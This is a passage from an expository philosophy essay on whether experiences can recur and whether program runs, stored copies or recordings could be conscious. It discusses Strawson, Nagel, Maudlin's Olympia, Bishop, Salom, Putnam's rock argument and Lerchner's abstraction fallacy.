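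Strawson connected this with how we tell people apart. In the summary that Latta, in *Strawson's Argument against the Cartesian Thesis*, quotes, the argument runs as follows:

1. I can ascribe experiences to myself only if I can ascribe them to others.
2. I can ascribe experiences to others only if I can identify other subjects of experience.
3. I cannot identify others if I can identify them only as subjects of experience.

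Strawson concluded that the owners of experiences must also have bodies. If two bodiless minds had exactly the same experiences, nobody could say which was which, just as nobody could with Black's two identical spheres. People have bodies in different places, so we can point to one of them. Even if he was right, his conclusion concerns how we identify the owners of experiences, and does not rule out a second owner having an experience of the same type.

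*Strawson's transcendental deduction* raises two objections to the claim about ownership itself. The first is that Strawson confused two kinds of necessity. Even if every experience must have an owner, it does not follow that each experience had to have the owner it has. Similarly, a race that someone wins must have a winner, but a different runner might have won it. The second is that we can distinguish mental events as we distinguish physical events, without referring to their owners.

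In section 253 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned what it means to say that another person can't have my pains, and asked what the criterion of identity for pains is. We can distinguish the chair that was here yesterday from another just like it. But if it makes sense to say that my pain is the same as yours, then we can both have the same pain. Wittgenstein added that conjoined twins might even feel pain in the same place. He also described someone who struck his own chest and insisted that nobody else could have *this* pain, and replied that stressing the word "this" does not supply a criterion of identity.

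If we count experiences as Bayne does, separately for each subject, then nobody else can have my pain, but only because of how we chose to count. Whether there is a correct way to count experiences, rather than just a convenient one, matters more in thought experiments about duplicate minds.

In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), Thomas Nagel argued that we cannot know what it is like for a bat to perceive by echolocation. He said that his argument did not rely on experience being private to its owner. By a point of view he meant a type, which more than one individual can have. He thought people can often take up points of view other than their own, and find it easier the more they resemble the other creature. Another bat would presumably have no trouble with the bat's point of view.

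Bergson thought that an objective description omits what belongs to one individual alone, whereas Nagel thought that it fails to convey something countless bats have in common. Nagel's argument is a serious obstacle to learning from data what an experience is like, but it gives no reason to think that the experience could happen only once.

### Whether the object seen is part of the experience

The view that the cup a person sees is part of the experience is an instance of the phenomenal particularity thesis. According to this thesis, when Alice consciously sees a ball, that very ball is part of what her experience is like.

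M. G. F. Martin defends the thesis partly by reflecting on what seeing is like. An experience is a viewpoint on something, so to understand it we have to attend to that thing as it appears from that viewpoint. He also distinguishes an experience's phenomenal nature, which is unrepeatable, from its phenomenal character, which it shares with experiences of exactly the same quality. In *Two Conceptions of Phenomenology*, Beck describes another argument, which Anil Gomes and Craig French draw from several philosophers. When Alice sees the ball, it seems to her that *that* ball is there, and she can think about that ball and learn things about it. This is easy to explain if the ball itself is part of what her experience is like.

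The main objection is that swapping the ball seems to leave the experience unchanged. Alice looks at her blue ball, Bounce, and then closes her eyes. Somebody destroys Bounce and puts an exactly similar ball, Roll, in its place. When Alice opens her eyes, her experience seems to be like the first in every respect. If each ball were part of what the experience of it was like, the two experiences would have to differ. The objection also works if, the second time, Alice's brain is in the same state but she is hallucinating a ball.

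Neil Mehta raised the opposite problem. In his example, a person sees a glass of Bordeaux and looks away, and a friend spills the wine on the person's lap. The person now feels the same wine they saw. If the wine were part of what both experiences were like, the experiences should be alike in at least that respect, but seeing the wine and feeling it wet on the skin seem to have nothing in common.

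French and Gomes (2016), in *Still Particular*, reply that people always perceive a thing from some standpoint. The wine contributes to the first experience as seen from across a table, and to the second as felt on the lap. Since these contributions differ, the experiences need not be alike in any respect. This answers the objection, but if the wine contributes only in combination with a standpoint, people can't find its contribution by comparing how the two experiences feel.

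Mehta and Todd Ganson also describe an ideal imaginer, who can picture a snow-covered tree as vividly and steadily as most people see one. They argue that seeing the tree and imagining it would surely be alike for this person, although only seeing involves a real tree. French and Gomes answer that nobody has an ideal imaginer to question, and that the two experiences could be alike without sharing a part, just as a wax lemon resembles a real one despite being a very different thing. They also mention Martin's suggestion that imagining resembles seeing because it represents an experience of seeing.

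Beck thinks the two sides have reached an impasse because they mean different things by what an experience is like. In a narrow sense, it includes only how things appear to Alice, such as her being appeared to in a roundish and bluish way. She can have these properties whether or not Bounce exists. In a broad sense, it also includes properties such as being someone to whom *Bounce* appears roundish, which she can't have unless Bounce exists or once existed. The thesis is false in the narrow sense and true in the broad sense. Beck recommends keeping both, because the narrow sense fits what people can tell by introspection and the broad sense helps explain how Alice can think about Bounce and not Roll.

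Beck uses a comparison with judgments to explain how what an experience is like could change without the person being able to notice. If I judge that Bob is tall, and his identical twin Charlie instantly replaces him, I may then judge that Charlie is tall. The two judgments are about different men, but I can't tell this by introspection.

Whether an experience can be fully reproduced without its object depends on which sense is used. Beck defends the claim that, in ordinary humans, the same internal brain state always makes things appear the same way. If that is true, recreating the state would reproduce everything about the experience in the narrow sense, even with no ball in the room. Mehta's side would regard that as a full reproduction of what the experience was like. In the broad sense, the reproduction would be incomplete because Bounce would not be appearing to anyone, even though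 Alice could not notice the difference.

William Fish and Heather Logue go further, holding that a total hallucination, in which the person perceives nothing, has no phenomenal character at all. If they are right, recreating the brain state without an object would produce no experience of the required type, however convincing it seemed. Martin and Adam Pautz criticize this view, though Martin also thinks that objects are part of perceptual experience. Beck adds that the objection about similarity does not depend on hallucinations, since Mehta can restate it using the ideal imaginer.

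Even in the broad sense, an experience of Bounce can occur more than once. While the ball exists, Alice can look at it twice from the same place in the same light, and it can look the same to her both times. It can also look that way to a friend who takes her place. The phenomenal particularity thesis says that the experience depends on a particular ball, but this does not by itself tie the experience to one moment or one person. The thesis also does not apply to headaches, which are not perceptions of any object like the ball.

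## Programs, stored copies, runs and replays

A written description of a headache and a computer program are both data, but a computer can also execute the program. Computational functionalists think executing the right program would be enough to produce a headache. Critics often reply that a program is the wrong kind of thing to have a headache, because a program is general and each headache happens once. Whether this reply works depends on what the critics mean by "program", since people use the word for several different things.

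### What comes into existence when a program starts

Pollock (2005), in *Virtual Machines and the Mind/Body Problem*, distinguishes three meanings of "your word processor". It can mean an abstract program that many people use. It can mean the copy on your computer, which exists whether or not it is running. Or it can mean what computer scientists call a virtual machine, which comes into existence only when you start the program. Someone who runs two copies of one word processor creates two virtual machines, which can operate on the same computer at the same time.

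A virtual machine is distinct from the picture on the screen. If you turn the monitor off, you can still type into an open window, and the text will be there when you turn the monitor on again. If you attach a second monitor, one window can appear as two patterns of light. Pollock admits that this is puzzling but thinks that virtual machines are "mundane" and can be explained without supposing a parallel virtual world. He suggests that minds might be virtual machines too.

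Pollock also distinguishes events from states of affairs. A baseball game is an event. It has a location, exists only while it is going on, and includes everything that happens in it, such as the third inning. A person's having a cup of coffee is a state of affairs, and it can obtain on many mornings. In these terms, a person's having a headache can obtain on Monday and Wednesday, but Monday's headache is an event that was over by Tuesday. A run of a program is an event in the same sense.

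### Why a mind might not be a program

Williams holds that felt qualities belong to a physical system, which computations leave out. Even two identical systems would therefore have separate experiences, and an abstract description can refer to felt qualities without having any.

All of this could be true of algorithms without refuting the view that Williams opposes. Williams defines the "Computational Thesis" as the view that any *system* that a certain algorithm describes is conscious. The thesis attributes experiences to concrete systems, not to the algorithm, so its supporters can agree that two machines following one algorithm have two experiences, and add that these are tokens of one type.

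Williams accepts that having many implementations of one algorithm is not a problem in itself, but worries about implementations made of very different things. If a loud noise makes a friend jump, we have strong evidence that the friend felt something like what we felt, because the friend behaves like us and has a body like ours, down to the molecules. A machine-learning model resembles us mainly at an abstract level, so Williams doubts that its experiences, if it has any, are like ours. This may be a good reason for doubt, but it concerns what machines are made of, so it would apply even to a program that ran only once.

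In the magazine Nautilus, the philosopher Susan Schneider argues that Data, the android in *Star Trek*, would not survive by uploading his artificial brain to his ship's computer as aliens are about to dismantle him. A program, she says, is an abstract entity like an equation, with no location and no effects, but minds cause events, and we can tell by introspection that time passes for us. "The Tesla Model 3" can refer to a type of car or to the one in your driveway, and the type survives when a crusher destroys your car. Similarly, the upload creates a new token of Data's type of mind, but the original android is still destroyed.

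Schneider's conclusion is about survival, which requires the same token to continue. She assumes for the sake of discussion that an android could be conscious, and on that assumption the ship's computer would be running another mind of the same type. Her argument therefore leaves open whether data could produce another experience of the same type.

Mark Okrent reaches a similar conclusion about thought, drawing on Martin Heidegger. For Heidegger, something can have thoughts about things only if it uses tools as its society says they should be used. A hammer may work well as a paperweight, but that is not what it is for. A program specifies what a machine *will* do, and Okrent argues that no such specification can capture what something *should* do. He concludes that no program could define what it is to have a mind. But he thinks a computer running a program might have one, because its behaviour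 could follow both the program and social norms.

### A run also happens only once

A run has the features that the argument from particularity attributes to an experience. It starts and stops at particular times on a particular machine. If someone executes the program again tomorrow, Kim's condition implies that this is a different run. The argument therefore rules out that the abstract program has a headache, but not that the run does.

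It doesn't exclude the stored copy either, since a disk is a particular physical object. But a disk in a drawer isn't carrying out any computation, so functionalists deny that it has a headache.

Maudlin (1989) points out in *Computation and Consciousness* that slowing a computer down does not change what it computes. A machine could take one step every thousand years, with its parts scattered between steps. If the right computation is enough for a toothache, this machine could have one that lasted for billions of years. Maudlin found this very odd but could not turn it into an objection. The number of runs could also be unclear, for example if one machine gradually split into two.

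Kim's condition also requires an object that the event happens to, and it isn't obvious what that would be. In *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence*, Olson (2019) asks whether the thinking being would be the computer, a part of it, the program running on it or something else, and finds it hard to give a satisfying answer. The computer seems a poor candidate if it can run two virtual machines at once, each with different experiences.

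In Maudlin's example, running a certain program always produces a toothache, and a man runs it by hand, by shuffling cards. We would not expect his own tooth to hurt. Any toothache would belong to some other subject that depends on his activity. Pollock's virtual machine is one candidate for that subject. Maudlin uses the example against John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. Searle assumed that any understanding would have to be the man's.

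### A lamp and a recording of it

If experiences belong to runs, it matters what counts as a run. Replaying a recording of a run is also a dated event, and it can go through the same states in the same order. Two lamps show how a run and a replay differ. The first has a push button. Each press switches the lamp on or off, and without a press it stays as it is. The second has no button, and a rotating cylinder with pins, like the one in a music box, switches it on and off according to a record of the first lamp's states.

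| | Start | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original button presses** | | press | none | press | press |
| Live lamp | off | on | on | off | on |
| Recording | off | on | on | off | on |
| **Different button presses** | | press | press | press | press |
| Live lamp | off | on | off | on | off |
| Recording | off | on | on | off | on |

With the original presses, someone watching only the bulbs couldn't tell the lamps apart. An extra press at tick 2 would change the live lamp's behavior but not the recording's. Someone could also leave the presses alone and turn both lamps off by hand just after tick 2. The press at tick 3 would then turn the live lamp on, because its next state depends on its present one. The recorded lamp would be off at tick 3 whether or not anyone had turned it off, because its state then depends only on the cylinder.

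Functionalists can say that the live lamp computes something and the recorded lamp does not. They usually argue that computing requires the right counterfactuals, which are facts about what would have happened if things had been different. But it is hard to see how a toothache happening now could depend on responses that the system never has to make.

### Maudlin's Olympia

Maudlin turned this difficulty into an argument against computational theories of consciousness. He used Turing machines, which are simple idealised computers. A Turing machine has a head that reads one symbol at a time from a tape, may change it, moves along the tape and enters a new internal state, all according to a fixed table of rules. The argument concerns three claims:

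1. *Sufficiency.* For a given experience, such as a toothache, there is a program and a tape such that any machine running that program on that tape has the experience while it does so.
2. *Necessity.* Nothing has the experience unless it is carrying out some non-trivial computation.
3. *Supervenience.* Two systems engaged in exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences, if any, over that period.

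Maudlin argued that these claims cannot all be true, by designing a machine that runs the program with as little activity as possible:

1. Start with Klara, an ordinary machine that runs the toothache program. She could be clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system. Her tape is a row of water troughs, and a full or empty trough stands for one of two symbols.
2. Note the order in which Klara visits the troughs during the toothache, and rearrange them in that order. If she visits a trough twice, put a second trough at the later position and connect the two with a pipe, so that they always have the same contents.
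3. Replace Klara with an arm that moves along the row from left to right. It carries a hose and strikes rods that open drains, so it fills and empties exactly the troughs that Klara would have filled and emptied. The arm does this whatever the troughs contain. Like the cylinder that controls the lamp, it computes nothing of interest.
4. Put a float in each trough and fix it at the water level that Klara would have found there. As the arm passes, it briefly releases the float. Connect each float by a chain to a separate copy of Klara, which a wooden block holds motionless in the state she would have been in at that point.
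5. If a trough ever has the wrong contents, its float moves and pulls the block away. That copy of Klara starts running and the arm stops.

Maudlin calls the complete machine Olympia. It would do what the program requires whatever was on the tape, so it meets the counterfactual conditions and is running the program. Sufficiency implies that Olympia has a toothache when the arm passes along the original tape. But on that tape no float moves and every copy of Klara stays still, so essentially only the arm is active. Necessity implies that the arm alone has no toothache, and supervenience implies that adding motionless machinery cannot give the arm one.

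A defender might say that adding the machinery does change the physical activity, because it changes what the machine would have done in other circumstances. Maudlin replies that removing pins a pinball never touches changes where the ball would have gone on other launches, but not its actual path or the reasons for it. He also describes a thin piece of metal hanging between the gears of each motionless Klara, which doesn't touch the gears but would jam them if they started to turn. With the metal there, Olympia is no longer running the program. The computational theory therefore implies that her toothache has gone, even though nothing in the machine has touched the metal.

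In another version, Maudlin imagines the chains slowly rusting until they are too weak to withstand a float's pull. The toothache would have to stop at that moment, although nothing in Olympia moves differently. He then applies the idea to a brain. Suppose researchers record the firing of every nerve cell during two periods and the recordings match exactly. But between the two periods, one connection that played no part in either has broken. A computationalist might have to say that the person was conscious only during the first period.

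One reply is to reject supervenience as Maudlin states it and say that experience depends on a system's structure as well as its activity. This is compatible with physicalism, since the hanging metal is a physical object. Some properties also depend on things that do nothing, as when a building is safe tonight because of a sprinkler system that never switches on. But safety depends partly on what would happen in a fire, and a toothache does not seem to depend on what would happen if the tape were different. Maudlin allows that intelligence and understanding look more like safety than toothaches do, although he thinks they raise similar problems.

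Maudlin's Olympia argument does less damage to functionalism than it may seem to. It does not count against conscious machines made of silicon or water pipes, and Maudlin allows that the right computational structure may be necessary for consciousness. He concludes that this structure can't be sufficient, and that the activity itself must support the counterfactuals. In an ordinary computer or a brain, the parts that would respond to a change are mostly the parts that are already active. Olympia separates the two sets of parts, which requires an enormous amount of idle machinery.

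### Bishop and Chalmers on unused alternatives

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) used a different method to argue that unused alternatives make no difference. He begins with a machine of Alan Turing's, a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless someone applies a brake. A diagram of everything the wheel could do has branches, because each step depends on the brake. But if the brake stays off, the wheel just repeats positions 1, 2, 3. Any computer likewise follows a single sequence of states once its input is fixed, and a simple counter could step through a matching sequence.

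The philosopher David Chalmers had already called a single unbranching sequence a "completely uninteresting kind of structure", which even a clock and dial would have. He requires a conscious system to have the branches as well. Bishop replied by adapting Chalmers's "fading qualia" argument, in which chips gradually replace the cells of a brain, each doing exactly what the old cell did. If the person's experience of red faded, they would still insist that it was as vivid as ever, and Chalmers found it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong.

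Bishop imagines a conscious robot looking at a red square and repeatedly reporting its colour. At one branch in its program, he removes the alternative that the robot does not take. He repeats this until no branches remain and the robot goes through a fixed sequence of states. If the branches matter to the robot's experience of red, that experience must at some point stop being vivid. Yet each robot differs from the one before only in lacking instructions that neither robot executes. Bishop concludes that the last robot has the same experience as the first, and that functional organisation cannot explain experience.

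According to Bishop, Chalmers objected that the cases are not parallel because each chip preserves the brain's organisation, whereas Bishop's changes turn a robot that responds to its surroundings into a "clockwork toy". Bishop answered that losing sensitivity to the surroundings can't matter by itself. If the link from the robot's camera broke and left an image of a red square permanently in its memory, the robot would report red whatever was in front of it, but there would be no reason to think it had stopped seeing red.

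The broken camera shows that an experience can continue without sensitivity to the outside world, as it does in dreams. But the rest of that robot's program is intact, so if someone changed the stored image to green, the robot would report green. Bishop's final robot lacks both this internal sensitivity and the external kind, and the internal kind is the one that matters to Chalmers's theory.

The abstract of a talk called *counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* presents Bishop as concluding that computationalism is incompatible with physicalism, because computationalists must allow two states to feel different when they differ only in their counterfactuals, which is not a physical difference. The abstract rejects this conclusion. Bishop's argument, as presented there, overstates the problem, because deleting an instruction changes the physical contents of the robot's memory.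 As with Olympia, computationalists must explain how a physical difference can matter when it has no effect on what is happening.

Bishop's procedure also combines two ways of removing a branch. The first is to make the robot jam if it ever needs the missing alternative. The red image still triggers the next step, so everything that was active before is still active. The second is to make the next step happen whatever the image is, so the image no longer triggers anything and the activity itself has changed. Bishop replaces each branching step with one that has a single outcome, which suggests the second way, but his claim that nothing relevant has changed is convincing only for the first.

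### From a brain to a written number

Salom (2020), in *The hard problem and the measurement problem*, tries to get from a conscious brain to a mere record in small steps. He assumes that classical physics, meaning physics without quantum mechanics, is enough to explain both the brain and consciousness. Simplified, the argument runs:

1. If two agents behave alike in every relevant way, including how they talk about their own experience, then either both are conscious or neither is.
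2. A classical computer could simulate a brain well enough to control an android that behaves like a person.
3. The computer could simulate the android's body and surroundings as well. Salom borrows the name Data for an android who is strolling happily through a virtual world when a door slams on his finger.
4. The computer's speed and materials do not matter. A wooden Turing machine could run the same simulation by pressing Xs and Os into sand.
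5. The machine could write each new state on a fresh row instead of changing the old one. It would leave a complete log of the simulation.
6. A second machine could copy the log row by row, making the same marks in the same order. Nothing about the difference between the machines could explain why one would produce pain and the other would not.
7. The marks and the surface do not matter either. Since Xs and Os can stand for digits, a brain has no more power to produce experience than the writing of a certain enormous number.

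The sand is meant to remove the mystique of computers. The wooden mechanism could be very simple, since some Turing machines that can run any program have only 22 instructions. Salom also adds a screen made of a million of the symbols, which form a picture of Data when someone arranges them in a square. An observer might have to wait a thousand years for each new picture.

Salom thinks there are two ways to accept the conclusion, and finds neither plausible. If neither the brain nor the number produces experience, nobody has ever felt pain, which introspection refutes. He thinks calling pain an illusion doesn't help, because something must still make it an illusion of pain rather than of the taste of ice cream. If both produce experience, it would be cruel to write certain numbers and a duty to write others.

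The second option also makes experiences hard to count. Suppose someone writes the number in reflective ink and switches on a lamp at one end. The light reaches the digits in order and so copies the number. If the lamp flickers, Data hurts his finger again, and perhaps also whenever the light changes colour slightly. The number of injuries would depend on how large a colour change we decided to count.

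Salom attributes the result to the assumption about classical physics and looks to quantum mechanics to avoid it. Other readers could treat the result as a refutation of computational functionalism, since that view supports steps 2 to 4. Both conclusions depend on the rest of the argument. Step 1 is questionable because it ignores how an agent produces its behaviour, and a giant table of stored answers might also behave like a person. But a computational functionalist can skip step 1 by starting from a simulation that reproduces the brain's computations as well as its behaviour.

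### The step from computing to copying

Step 6 is harder to defend. If F is the rule that the first machine follows, each row that it writes comes from the row before:

row(n + 1) = F(row(n)).

In the copy, each row comes from the matching row of the old log:

copy(n + 1) = row(n + 1).

If the wind changes an X to an O in the latest row, the first machine continues from the altered row, so later rows may differ and Data's finger may escape the door. The copying machine reads from the log, so it still writes the same next row.

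Salom accepts that the two machines are not computationally equivalent. But he holds that "computation" is only our name for certain movements of wood and sand, and he asks which of these movements could make the difference. A row of dominoes suggests an answer. Normally each domino knocks over the next, but someone could instead push each one over separately, just when it would have fallen anyway. Each domino would move in almost the same way, but none would make another fall. This is an ordinary physical difference in what actually happens, not just in what would have happened. Functionalists define mental states by their causes and effects, so they have a principled reason to treat a run differently from a copy of its log.

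They have not explained why a series of events would produce pain if each event caused the next, but not if each were caused separately. Salom is right to ask, but nobody has answered that question for nerve cells either.

Salom connects the computing and copying machines by a series of hybrids, and argues that no single change in the series could remove the pain. But each row's dependence on the one before disappears along the series, and the pain might disappear with it. Data's reports would not reveal this, because the marks that encode "my finger hurts" are the same in every version. In the copy, they were copied from the log.

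In a more difficult case of Salom's, someone puts the computing machine back at the first row without erasing the log. The machine works out each symbol again, moves to the next row and finds the symbol already there. The log still determines how the gears turn, but the machine no longer changes any sand. Salom asks why, if this rerun produces a second pain, a person running a finger along the rows would not produce one too. If the rerun does not produce a second pain, the first one depended on moving sand. During the rerun the machine resembles Olympia, since it would correct any wrong symbol but never has to.

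The cases differ in two ways, which the literature often treats together:

| System | Do its present contents drive the next step? | Would it respond correctly to other contents? |
|---|---|---|
| Klara | yes | yes |
| Klara, altered so that she jams on any other tape | yes | no |
| Olympia | no | yes |
| The arm alone, the recorded lamp and the copying machine | no | no |

Someone who thinks only activity matters will group the two Klaras together and deny that Olympia is more conscious than the arm, while someone who thinks only counterfactuals matter will group Klara with Olympia. Either view classifies a recording differently from an ordinary run. Someone who treats the recording and the run as equals has to hold that the sequence of states matters but what produces it does not.

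That view has some appeal when applied to brains. In "The Story of a Brain", Arnold Zuboff imagines cutting the connections between nerve cells and attaching to each cell a cartridge that makes it fire exactly when it would have fired with the connections intact. He then scatters the cells across the universe. Every cell still fires on schedule, so if the pattern of firing is all that matters, the experience should continue. Zuboff regarded this as absurd. Maudlin, who discusses the story, agrees that the pattern of firing is not enough, because the cells no longer affect one another and the system no longer runs the same program.

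No experiment has tested this. Penfield's electrode made patients hear voices by stimulating one place in the brain, and the rest of the brain responded through its normal connections. A test would require replacing those connections throughout the brain while making every cell fire on schedule. Even then, the patient's report would come from the schedule, so it would be no better evidence than Data's.

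### Patterns without any run

Someone still has to write down Salom's number, but a few writers who accept that patterns are enough question even that requirement. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that the inhabitants of a simulated world would exist for themselves whether or not any computer ran the simulation. The physicist Max Tegmark holds that the physical world is a mathematical structure and that all mathematical structures exist. He has asked whether running a simulation could make the simulated world any more real, since its structure exists anyway.

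In an experiment in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a simulated copy of Paul Durham counts aloud while computers calculate his states in a scrambled order and in different places. He notices nothing unusual. He infers that the states of a mind could be scattered through the universe like dust and still form a mind, without any computer to connect them.

The experiment can't support this inference. Each of the copy's states already includes a memory of counting up to that point, so he would report an unbroken count however the states arose. Also, if each state depends on the one before, something must normally have worked out the scrambled states in order first, and the copy's experience might have occurred then.

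These writers reject the premise, in the argument from particularity, that every experience happens once. A pattern is a type, so if an experience simply is a pattern, two headaches that felt exactly alike would be one headache, and it would not have happened at any particular time. Schneider's objection that we notice time passing applies to this view. Its defenders can reply that a pattern may contain an order, as the digits of pi do, and that an experience of time passing is one such ordered pattern.

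Salom raises a more serious difficulty for the claim that copying a number is enough. Light constantly falls on irregular surfaces throughout the universe. If any pattern in any code is enough, some of these surfaces will happen to encode an experience exactly like yours, and over a long enough time they could far outnumber the brains that do so. If they did, you would almost certainly be one of the accidental patterns. Your apparent memories of learning about brains and computers would then be accidents too, and you would have no reason to believe the evidence about brains that the argument started from.

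## Whether a process computes on its own or only under an interpretation

A run of a program happens once, at a particular place and time, so functionalists can attribute a headache to the run without attributing it to anything general. This reply works only if the machine carries out the computation regardless of how anyone interprets it. Interpreting a person's brain in a certain way doesn't give that person a headache. If a machine computes only because somebody interprets it as computing, then computing can't be what gives the machine a headache.

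### Mapping physical states to computational states

Implementation is the relation between a physical process and the computation it carries out. Philosophers usually define it with a mapping, f, which assigns a computational state to each relevant physical state. Suppose that physical laws take a machine from state p to state p′, and that the rules of a computation lead from state A to state A′. The machine implements this step if

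f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′.

For a lamp with a push button, the mapping f might assign 1 to the glowing bulb and 0 to the dark one. Pressing the button then lights the bulb and moves the computation from 0 to 1. The definition does not say where f comes from. If any mapping is acceptable, the computation the lamp performs depends on which mapping someone chooses.

### AND or OR

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, illustrate the problem with an example from Spencer and colleagues. An electronic gate has two input wires and one output wire, each at either 0 or 5 volts. The output is at 5 volts only when both inputs are.

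| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 V means 1 | If 0 V means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

A logic gate that outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are 5 volts computes AND if 5 volts means 1. It computes OR if 0 volts means 1, because the output is then 1 when at least one input is 1. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that what a system computes always depends partly on an observer's choice. They accept that fewer functions fit a more complex circuit, but think some dependence remains.

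A gate that computes AND under one labelling of its voltages computes OR under the opposite labelling, but the two descriptions agree about everything the gate does. Exchanging 0 and 1 throughout the AND table gives the OR table, so the tables describe one structure in two notations. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) compares this to a triangle on a graph, whose angles stay the same when the axes are swapped. Calling a voltage "1" is a convention that doesn't affect whether the voltage switches the next transistor. Functionalists can therefore say that experience depends on the structure that all the labellings share.

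Philosophers of computation also discuss gates with more than two voltage levels, which are harder to deal with. Suppose that each wire can be at 0, 2.5 or 5 volts. The output is at 5 volts when both inputs are at 5, at 0 volts when both are at 0, and at 2.5 volts otherwise. Someone who counts only 5 volts as 1 will find an AND gate, while someone who also counts 2.5 volts as 1 will find an OR gate. They disagree about which voltages to group together, and exchanging 0 and 1 does not turn one grouping into the other.

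Both groupings, however, follow real regularities in how the gate responds, so the gate has both structures whether or not anyone looks at it. The example shows that one process can carry out several computations at once, but it doesn't show that the process carries out none by itself. A functionalist then has to explain which of these computations matters for experience, or accept that more than one does.

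### Putnam's theorem

The philosopher Hilary Putnam helped found computational functionalism in the 1960s, but by 1988 he had rejected it. In *Representation and Reality*, he argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton (an abstract machine with a finite number of states).

Take a rock. Light and other influences from its surroundings keep changing it, so Putnam assumed that it is never in exactly the same total state twice, much as James assumed about the brain. Call its states over six seconds p₁ to p₆. To show that the rock implements a machine that alternates between states A and B, define f as follows:

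f(p₁) = f(p₃) = f(p₅) = A and f(p₂) = f(p₄) = f(p₆) = B.

Whenever the rock is in a state that counts as A, physical laws take it to one that counts as B, and from B they take it back to one that counts as A. No total state occurs twice, so f can give each state a single value. The same method works for any other sequence of computational states, including the one a toothache program would go through.

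Bishop's "Dancing with Pixies" argument builds on this result. If the right computation is enough for consciousness, and a rock carries out every computation, then the rock has every experience that a computation could produce. Bishop considers this absurd and concludes that computation is not enough for consciousness.

Chalmers replied that the mapping must also hold for inputs that did not occur. For every state p and every input i that the computation allows, the mapping must satisfy

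f(next(p, i)) = rule(f(p), i),

where "next" is what the physical system would do and "rule" is what the program requires. Putnam's mapping covers only the six states that the rock actually went through. If someone had warmed the rock after two seconds, it would have entered some other state, and nothing ensures that this state would have led on to the ones the program requires. Chalmers also wanted a complex computational state to have components, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system. In a computer, changing one memory cell can change what happens next in others. The grains of a rock do not affect one another in the way that a toothache program would require.

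Bishop's argument about the robot is an objection to making experience depend on what a system would have done in other circumstances. It does not make Chalmers's condition any easier for a rock to satisfy, so Putnam's theorem refutes only definitions of implementation that require a system's states to match just a single run of the program.

Kanai and Ma think that Chalmers's condition is still too weak. An observer might devise an elaborate code that works for all the relevant inputs, even though the distinctions it draws between states make no difference to how the system behaves. They therefore require each computational state to correspond to a distinction that has effects within the system. They call this stricter relation intrinsic realization.

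### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that no such requirement can remove the observer. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but the paper presents his own views and not the company's. The argument starts from the origin of the abstract states in the definition of implementation:

1. To form a concept such as red, an agent must experience many instances of red and extract what they have in common.
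2. The abstract states A and A′ are concepts, so they exist only in agents who have experiences.
3. The physical states p and p′ have no meaning of their own. An agent assigns them to concepts, and this assignment is the mapping f.
4. So nothing computes unless there is an agent who already has experiences.
5. So computation cannot be what produces experience.

Lerchner calls this agent the mapmaker. He thinks physical processes produce consciousness, conscious agents form concepts, and these agents then invent computation. Functionalists, in his view, get the order wrong when they hold that physical processes produce computation, which then produces consciousness. The abstraction fallacy is treating a computational description as if it were the physical process it describes.

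To support step 3, Lerchner distinguishes discretization from alphabetization. In discretization, a transistor settles at a stable voltage for purely physical reasons. Alphabetization is treating a whole range of voltages as the single symbol "1", which he thinks only a mapmaker can do. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical event, but it may make no difference to the computation.

A small difference between two voltages that represent the same symbol may make almost no difference to the next transistor. Engineers design digital circuits so that small variations in one component do not affect what the next one does. People chose to group the two voltages together, but once the circuit is built, it responds to both in the same way even if everyone forgets what the symbols meant.

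Lerchner also describes a "melody paradox", in which a device steps through a fixed series of voltages that someone could read as a melody, as the same melody backwards or as a stream of share prices. Reading the voltages as prices changes what they are about, but not how the device works.

The voltages cannot always be read as the melody backwards. Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, for example, opens with one note played three times and then a lower note. Suppose the voltages are a, a, a, b. The reversed melody starts with the low note, so a would have to stand for the low note at the first step and the higher note at the second. No fixed code can do this. A code that also depended on the time could, but this is Putnam's method again, and it fits only one run.

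### Simulation and instantiation

For Lerchner, simulating a process means manipulating symbols to track it, and instantiating it means bringing about the same physical activity. A chip that simulates photosynthesis makes no glucose. A mechanical heart pumps blood but doesn't release hormones as a living heart does, and Lerchner says patients often have subtle health problems as a result. He thinks replacing nerve cells with chips would similarly leave out the metabolism that experience depends on, so he rejects Chalmers's fading qualia argument.

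These examples do not settle whether a simulated brain would have experiences. A mechanical heart really pumps, since anything that moves fluid in the right way is pumping, and a computer that simulates an adding machine really adds. A good enough simulation of a brain will include a headache if having one is like adding, but not if it is like releasing a hormone. Kanai and Ma add that a system people use as a simulation may also have the organisation that matters for consciousness.

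Lerchner also makes a causal argument. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything feels pain, and it would switch the same way if the symbol it processes referred to nothing. The critical essay *Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy* replies that symbol processing has physical effects, as when a signal in a robot closes a gripper. Lerchner would agree that the signal has effects but deny that its meaning does.

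However, a nerve cell also fires because its voltage crosses a threshold, and Lerchner does not conclude from this that pain has no effects in people, because he takes pain to be a physical process in the body. A functionalist can similarly take a machine's pain to be the physical process of running the program, not the meaning that someone gives its symbols. The pain would then have whatever effects the circuits have.

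Some functionalists say that consciousness emerges from complex computation as wetness emerges from large numbers of water molecules. Lerchner replies that wetness results from what the molecules physically do, whereas making a description more complicated does not turn it into the thing described. Others think that cameras and arms could give a robot's symbols meaning. He accepts that they connect the symbols to things in the world, but says that a weather model does not become the atmosphere when it is connected to live sensors. Both answers assume that computation is only a description, so they will not persuade anyone who doubts his main argument.

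### Whether concepts require experience

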